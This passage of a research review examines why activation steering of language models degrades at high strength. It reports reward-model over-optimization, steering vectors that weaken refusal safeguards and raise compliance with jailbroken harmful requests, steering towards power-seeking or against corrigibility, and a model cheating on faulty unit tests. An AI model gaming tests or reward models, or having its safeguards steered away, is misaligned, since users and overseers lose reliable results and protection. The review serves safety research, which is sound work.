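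RE-Control did much worse in their comparison. With Gemma 3 4B and one of the two reward models, its answers to one set of prompts scored 0.00003 for diversity, where 1 means no repetition, compared with 0.71 for best-of-1,024. The text had collapsed, and its reward was also much lower, at −10.8 against −4.8, so the reward model had penalized the collapse. However, Kanai and colleagues tuned RE-Control themselves, and Ashrafi and colleagues got much better results from it.

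### MISVO and its penalty

Entesari and colleagues also search for a separate vector at each token, added just before the output layer. Their method, MISVO, starts from the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose ideal solution is exponential tilting of whole answers. It then looks for the best model that steering vectors alone can produce, so steering here literally optimizes a reward.

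The KL of whole answers is hard to differentiate, because changing one token changes what follows. MISVO therefore maximizes

average reward − (λ/2) Σ uₜ·Fₜuₜ

where uₜ is the vector at token t and the sum runs over all tokens. Fₜ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the token probabilities respond to a push in each direction. Half of the product uₜ·Fₜuₜ is the variance formula that approximates KL for weak steering, so in the example with "yippee", steering at α = 1 would cost 0.15.

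MISVO starts with all vectors at zero and draws 16 answers, or 32 for the larger models. The reward model scores them, and the program compares each score with the average of the others. If three answers scored 8, 9 and 13, the differences would be −3, −1.5 and 4.5. The program then changes each vector to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, while the penalty pulls it back. This is a standard reinforcement-learning update applied to temporary vectors instead of the model's weights. After 16 rounds (32 for the larger models), MISVO returns the best answer from any round.

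Entesari and colleagues used a 1.2-billion-parameter model to compare several versions on 100 prompts from SHP, a collection of Reddit questions. The model generated 256 answers per prompt with each steering method.

| Method | Reward of best answer | KL of final model |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Same search, no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Penalty on KL estimated from samples | 8.49 | 120.1 |
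| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | not measured |

The KL figures sum the divergence at each token along text that the original model wrote, so they are not quite the KL of whole answers. By the usual formula, best-of-256 has a KL of about 4.5, and best-of-n would need about 10²¹ samples to reach MISVO's 47.5. Averaged over the maximum of 512 tokens, however, MISVO's total is only about 0.09 per token.

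The search without a penalty had more freedom to raise the reward but ended with a slightly lower one. If it had mainly been exploiting the reward model, we would expect a higher reward along with the larger KL. So the penalty seems to have prevented wasted or damaging movement more than exploitation. The 0.29 difference in reward could be chance, since rewards varied by more than 3 points between prompts, but the difference in KL is far too large to be chance.

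In this experiment, the average reward of AISP's answers fell in the later rounds. Entesari and colleagues consider this consistent with oversteering, although they note that the average alone cannot identify the cause. It was not the divergence that Goodhart's law predicts, because the reward is the proxy and it fell. Kanai and colleagues had seen the average rise throughout their own runs, but they used other models and answers of at most 128 tokens.

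AISP's headline score is the best reward found so far. It can never fall, even if every new answer is worse than the last, so a developer who monitored only that score would have missed the decline.

### When someone else grades the answers

On SHP, Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same reward model to guide the search and to score the results, so any answers it overrated would have counted as successes. The reward model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against smaller reward models makes true quality peak sooner. Entesari and colleagues also measured repetition and how closely each answer matched its prompt in meaning, but they say that neither measure rules out exploitation of the reward model.

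Their programming task is less open to this problem, because the reward is the share of unit tests (small automatic checks) that a program passes. On 120 problems, MISVO passed 73.9% of the tests with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, and best-of-n passed 70.3%. MISVO led by 2.2 percentage points on a second model and tied on a third. AISP had beaten best-of-n on all four models when the score came from a reward model, but it fell behind on two of the three models in the programming task. Its earlier gains may still have been real, because a pass rate also gives the search less information than a finely graded reward.

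Kanai and colleagues provide a better check because they used other graders. GPT-4 compared AISP's answers with those from best-of-1,024 in 12 combinations of model, reward model and dataset. AISP had the higher reward in all 12. GPT-4 preferred it in nine, rated the methods equal in two and slightly preferred best-of-n in one. The preference was often small, and each result came from only three trials of 100 prompts. With Llama-3-8B on SHP, AISP raised the reward from −2.38 to −1.39 and won 51% of comparisons and lost 42%. On prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, it raised the reward from −2.62 to −2.45 and won as often as it lost.

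One reward model, UltraRM, scored all the final answers, including those from searches guided by a different reward model, Eurus. AISP beat best-of-n by an average of 0.53 points when UltraRM also guided the search, but by only 0.20 when Eurus did. Some of the gain may therefore have been specific to the reward model that guided the search, although Eurus may also just be worse at guiding it.

At least part of the improvement was real. With UltraRM guiding the search, AISP solved 41.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 34.1% for best-of-n. HumanEval grades solutions with automatic tests, which the search did not use.

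The clearest hint of exploitation comes from Ashrafi and colleagues. They trained the value network with UltraRM and used Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and GPT-5.1 to judge the answers. The table covers Vicuna-7B on 1,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The last three columns show how often each judge preferred Vicuna-7B's answer to the one people had favoured in the dataset.

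| Method | UltraRM reward | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | −5.41 | 81.9% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| With margin term | −5.36 | 80.7% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| With margin term and regularizer | −5.29 | 82.9% | 85.6% | 74.6% |
| DPO | −5.59 | 85.1% | 89.0% | 81.2% |

The margin term trains the value network to score preferred answers above rejected ones. Adding it raised the reward but lowered all three win rates, which Ashrafi and colleagues suggest may reflect over-optimization and "reward hacking". The regularizer keeps the network's scores for the model's own answers close to its scores for preferred answers, and with it both the reward and the win rates rose. But the win rates had fallen by only 0.9 to 2.9 points, which could be chance, and the same pattern did not appear in the other three combinations of model and dataset.

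The DPO result in the last row is harder to dismiss. DPO, which trains the model's weights on people's choices and doesn't use UltraRM, had the lowest reward and the highest win rate with every judge. GPT-5.1 preferred it over the best steering method by nearly 7 points. By the judges' standards, then, UltraRM overrated the steered answers relative to DPO's. We would expect this if steering had exploited UltraRM, but DPO could also have learned something from people's choices that UltraRM does not measure. The judges were language models too, and neither Ashrafi and colleagues nor Kanai and colleagues asked people to grade the answers.

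## Telling an exploited proxy from a damaged model

Strong steering may fail because it damages the model by pushing activations off-manifold, or because the vector is a flawed proxy for the trait and stronger steering amplifies its flaws. The two explanations predict different results in several tests.

| Test | If steering damages the model | If steering exploits a flawed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random vector of the same length | Similar harm | Much less harm |
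| Reverse the vector | Harm in both directions | Side effects reverse too |
| Return steered activations to the normal range | Quality recovers | Caricature and side effects remain |
| Improve the direction but keep the length | Little benefit | Large benefit |

Weaker steering should help whether the steering exploits a flawed proxy or damages the model, so improvement from a method that merely steers less does not distinguish the two explanations. One vector can also cause both problems at once.

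### Random vectors of the same length

A random vector is a fair control only if it is as long as the steering vector. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) warns that researchers usually report steering strength in raw units, so the actual size of the intervention depends on the model and the vector's length. By its standard, a direction causes a concept only if steering along it makes the concept's words more likely relative to a control concept's words, steering along the control's direction does the opposite, and steering along random directions does neither.

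*Genesis Steering* (2026), which studies how training examples affect steering vectors, includes such a control. Across four conditions, a random direction produced the intended behaviour in at most 1% of outputs and degenerate text in at most 8%, so moving an activation that far in an arbitrary direction rarely broke the model. In the condition where the random direction did the most harm, several vectors built from examples produced the behaviour 92–95% of the time, with at most 3% degenerate text. Because these vectors worked at that strength, the control can't show why steering collapses at higher strengths.

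Safeguards seem more fragile, since even random directions can weaken them, as Xiong and colleagues note. Damage to the model and the content of the vector both seem to contribute to this weakening. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which covers six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 42%. The loss of safety depended on how much a vector overlapped with the refusal direction, the direction in activation space that makes a model refuse.

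### A small part of the vector that does much of the harm

Equal length does not guarantee equal disturbance, because later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the most sensitive ones. They chose a first word that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and estimated how sharply its log-probability curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. They then removed the 15 most sharply curved directions, e₁ to e₁₅, from the vector:

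v_clean = v − Σ (eᵢ·v) eᵢ

These directions accounted for only 1–5% of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector. A random vector in a 4,096-dimensional space would have about 15/4,096, or 0.4%, of its squared length there. A trait vector therefore has a larger component along the sensitive directions than a random vector of the same length, and the random control understates the damage. A fairer control would match the two vectors by the KL divergence they cause.

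The researchers built vectors to strengthen refusal, but the ordinary vectors weakened it. Cleaned vectors, with the sensitive part removed, strengthened it as intended. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering, 36–44% with the ordinary vector, and 88–98% with the cleaned one, depending on the layer. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 62%, 24–52% and 74–76%. The cleaned vector did better in all 25 comparisons, which covered sentiment and honest disagreement as well as refusal. It was less than 3% shorter than the original, so weaker steering can't explain the improvement.

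Reversing the vectors complicates the flawed-proxy explanation, which the better results from a better direction seem to favour. When Azizi and colleagues reversed them to weaken refusals, the cleaned vector again worked best. Qwen failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests with the cleaned vector, compared with 68% with the ordinary one. With only the sensitive part reversed, Qwen fully complied with 2% of requests and gave incoherent, partial answers to another 40%, while Llama refused everything. Most of the vector therefore raised or lowered refusal as intended, but the sensitive part disrupted the model whether it was added or reversed. That disruption looks like damage, but it comes from a few particular directions rather than the total distance moved.

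The paper also reports that steering along the sensitive directions alone reverses the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions tested. This claim is weaker because its measure counts an input as reversed whenever the undesired first word is more likely than the desired one, even if that was already true without steering. Random controls scored 60–86% on the same measure in most conditions, although random steering should help about as often as it hurts. The results for complete answers don't depend on this measure. They mostly concern the intended behaviours, but the researchers also checked for needless refusals.

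### Removing the part that weakens safeguards

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to improve the direction for safety. They steered three models towards or away from corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. For each vector, they trained a single direction r to remove. The training rewarded refusing harmful requests, while limiting both changes to the steering effect and extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, across several kinds of jailbreak.

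| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the trained direction largely preserved the steering effect and caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. Disturbing the activations therefore did not have to make the model less safe. Li and Kasneci conclude that the vector contained a separate component that weakened the model's safeguards.

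The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because removing a trained direction can also add a new effect. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents the trait and the second represents compliance with harmful requests. The vector v = (10, 0) has no effect on compliance. Removing the direction r = (0.1, 0.995) from it leaves about (9.9, −1), which has almost the same effect on the trait but also pushes towards refusal. Such an addition could explain why both Qwen models became safer than they were without steering, so the repair may have offset the harm without showing where it came from.

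### Whether a prompt could produce a steered state

The damage explanation depends on steering pushing activations outside their normal range, and in one strict sense it almost always does. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could produce exactly the same activation as steering does. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A steering vector will almost never move one of these points exactly onto another.

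They proved this first for random vectors and then for differences of means. The second case needed its own proof because a difference of means comes from the same model and might line up with its activations. A third theorem covers a vector chosen to match a state that some prompt produces. Even then, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

The theorems apply at any non-zero steering strength, so they cannot explain why weak steering works and strong steering fails. A steered activation could differ from every activation that a prompt produces and still be extremely close to one. Damage depends on the distance to the nearest such activation, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

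Their experiments on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters give some indication of the distance. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they accepted the closest token instead of an exact match, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, but that prompt produced unsteered answers. The steered states were therefore well away from any state the search could find, and they didn't resemble those of another prompt that asks for the behaviour.

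The researchers also tested longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. With enough examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Similar behaviour can thus come from quite different internal states. This is consistent with the finding of Bigelow and colleagues that examples and steering can replace each other, because their formula describes only the model's answers.

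### Cleaning up steered activations

If strong steering fails because activations are abnormal, making them normal again should help. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a network called GLP to do this. GLP is a diffusion model, the type of network many image generators use, trained on a billion ordinary activations. After adding αv, they mix the activation half and half with random noise, and GLP removes the noise in 20 steps. The result should keep the main content of the steered activation but look more like an activation from ordinary text. On unsteered activations, this procedure raised the language model's prediction loss by only 0.05 to 0.09, so it does little harm by itself.

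In one example, the vector represented terms for scientific testing methods. Without GLP, the model repeated a phrase about determining the method for the determination. With GLP, it wrote a readable sentence recommending the "National Association of Official Testing Methods". Both outputs used the same vector, so the repetition in the first came at least partly from the state of the activations.

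Luo and colleagues also tested GLP with 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, and with persona vectors for three traits on the chat version of the model. In both tests, GLP gave higher trait scores at the same level of fluency. In a separate test of positive sentiment on a smaller model, larger and better-trained versions of GLP helped more. The clean-up helped most when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation, which is where steering should do the most harm if the damage explanation is right.

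But GLP didn't restore normal quality. For the evil persona, the researchers compared answers at α = 2 without GLP and α = 3 with it, because both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. The GLP answer to a question about privacy described the model as "listening to the screams of despair". This answer was a better-written caricature, as the flawed-proxy explanation predicts.

The judges rated only the trait and fluency, so we don't know whether GLP also restores accuracy or safeguards. GLP handles each token's activation separately, so every activation in a sequence could look normal even if the sequence as a whole is abnormal. Some of the remaining damage may be of this kind.

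### Steering along a curve

Another repair keeps the activations within their normal range. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and found that the seven averages lie in order around a loop. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared moving from one day to another along the curve with moving in a straight line, as ordinary steering does.

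On a perfect circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where no day lies. Near the middle of such lines, the model's probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. The pattern was similar for months, letters and ages.

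The straight paths began and ended at ordinary activations, so pushing too hard did not cause the trouble in the middle. But the result fits a damaged model and an exploited proxy equally well. The straight line leaves the normal range of activations, and it is also a poor proxy for "later in the week", because the days form a loop, so no fixed direction means "later" everywhere. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) measures "naturalness" as the outputs' distance from their normal range, added up along the path. This measure doesn't cover the model's other abilities, and days of the week are much simpler than cheerfulness.

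*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to traits such as power-seeking and enthusiasm. Their method maps activations into a space where a curved path becomes straight, steers there, and maps the result back. It generally beat straight-line steering on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On artificial data with adjustable curvature, its advantage was largest when the data were most curved. This supports the view that a straight vector represents some traits badly, but Raval and colleagues mainly scored the intended traits, so it is unclear whether side effects fell too.

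### Keeping the activation's length fixed

Ordinary steering changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering at α = 1 moved (2, 1) to (5, 5), which is more than three times as long. The extra length matters even though each layer rescales its input, because later layers add their output to the unscaled total. If that total is three times as long, whatever they add counts for about a third as much, and the model is less able to adjust its answer to the prompt.

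Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, proposed a method called COAST that keeps the length fixed. The user chooses how closely the activation x should align with the steering direction. Among all the activations with that alignment and the original length, COAST looks for the one with the least collateral damage:

(x − h)·Σ(x − h)

Here h is the original activation, and the matrix Σ records how strongly ordinary activations vary in each direction. A change of a given size carries a larger penalty along a direction the model uses heavily than along one it rarely uses.

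The researchers steered four models to answer harmful requests and measured their accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks, including mathematics and general knowledge. Under ordinary steering, Gemma-2-9B had lost 10–20% of its benchmark performance by the time it answered 30–40% of the harmful requests. When the two methods were equally successful at getting requests answered, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate on the benchmarks than models steered the ordinary way. COAST is one of the few repairs whose designers checked untargeted abilities throughout, although each benchmark had only 100 questions.

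A simpler method did almost as well as COAST. It rotates the activation towards the steering direction without changing its length, and does nothing to limit collateral damage. Averaged over all steering strengths, its success rate was within about 2 percentage points of COAST's on every model, and its accuracy within about 0.3 points. Most of COAST's advantage over ordinary steering therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed. All these methods used the same steering direction, so most of the accuracy lost under ordinary steering was avoidable damage that the direction itself did not require.

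Nguyen and colleagues also found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on each benchmark. This is limited evidence about why accuracy falls, because stronger steering increases damage and reduces accuracy whatever the cause. A more direct test would rotate every activation to the same angle and change only its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes this design.

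### Steering only some tokens

Most programs add the steering vector at every token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) instead steered each token with probability p. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language. Adding fear or sadness required steering more tokens, and steering about 70% of them gave over three quarters of the full effect. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of steered tokens.

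The practical benefit is clear, but this is a weak test of the two explanations because steering half the tokens also reduces the total amount of steering. Eshraghi and colleagues kept α fixed as they lowered p and did not compare this with steering every token at half the strength, which might have worked just as well. The best α also rose as p fell, so the two settings partly substitute for each other. Classifiers scored only toxicity and emotion, so the results do not show whether steering fewer tokens protects other abilities.

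An intervention can also depend on the activation itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* tests a method called activation capping on Qwen3.5-27B. For a vector v of length 1 that points towards cheating, the program applies

h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

where τ is a threshold. If τ is 5, an activation with a projection of 8 moves back to 5, and one with a projection of 3 stays as it is. However long the program runs, it cannot push the projection below the threshold, so it cannot overshoot as ordinary steering does.

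The model received programming problems with faulty tests that only a cheating program could pass. It cheated on 27% of them without steering and on 3% or fewer with capping, which keeps the projection within its usual range. Its success on the ordinary versions of the problems hardly changed.

But adding a trained vector at every reasoning token worked even better. It reduced cheating to zero, and the model solved 82% of the ordinary problems, compared with 75% without steering. So constant steering doesn't have to damage a model if the direction is good and the strength is moderate. The researchers tuned both methods to work well, so neither result shows what happens when steering is too strong.

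The difference-of-means vector for cheating also had an effect outside programming. Adding it while the model wrote short stories made the main characters lie more often, and subtracting it made them lie somewhat less. The vector evidently captured something broader than cheating on tests. General damage to the model is an unlikely cause, because adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects.

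### How much each explanation accounts for

Damage seems to cause most of the collapse into repetition and fragments. GLP turned repetitive text into readable text without changing the vector. Much of the accuracy lost under ordinary steering also looks like damage, since a rotation at fixed length avoided most of it. MISVO's KL penalty reduced the disturbance without lowering the reward, which is also consistent with damage. Xu and colleagues' validity factor isn't further evidence, because they assume that leaving the manifold is the main cause of lost capability.

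A flawed proxy explains caricature, side effects that reverse when the vector is reversed, and inverted vectors that suppress the trait they detect better than damage to the model does. It probably also explains much of the safety loss, but it can't explain all of it, because random directions cause harm too. Nobody can yet say what percentage of the failures each cause explains, because no study has applied all of these tests to the same vector.

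Even a complete set of tests would leave some cases undecided. A small push in any of a few sensitive directions does great harm, and a vector that includes those directions both represents the trait poorly and damages the model. Results from GLP are similarly ambiguous, because it pulls activations towards those of ordinary text and may remove unusual content along with the damage.

The definitions also overlap. If the proxy is the projection, off-manifold damage is a case of extremal Goodhart. So the two explanations are alternatives only if the proxy is something a damaged model would also fail to satisfy, such as the trait score.

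Cleaning up steered activations and retesting the model could settle more than another sweep over steering strengths. Researchers could take the JSON-formatting vector that weakened safeguards in Xiong and colleagues' tests, train GLP on the model's ordinary activations, use it to clean up the steered ones, and rerun the safety tests at the same rate of valid JSON. If the safeguards returned, steering had probably weakened them by damaging the model. If they stayed weak, the vector itself was probably the cause.
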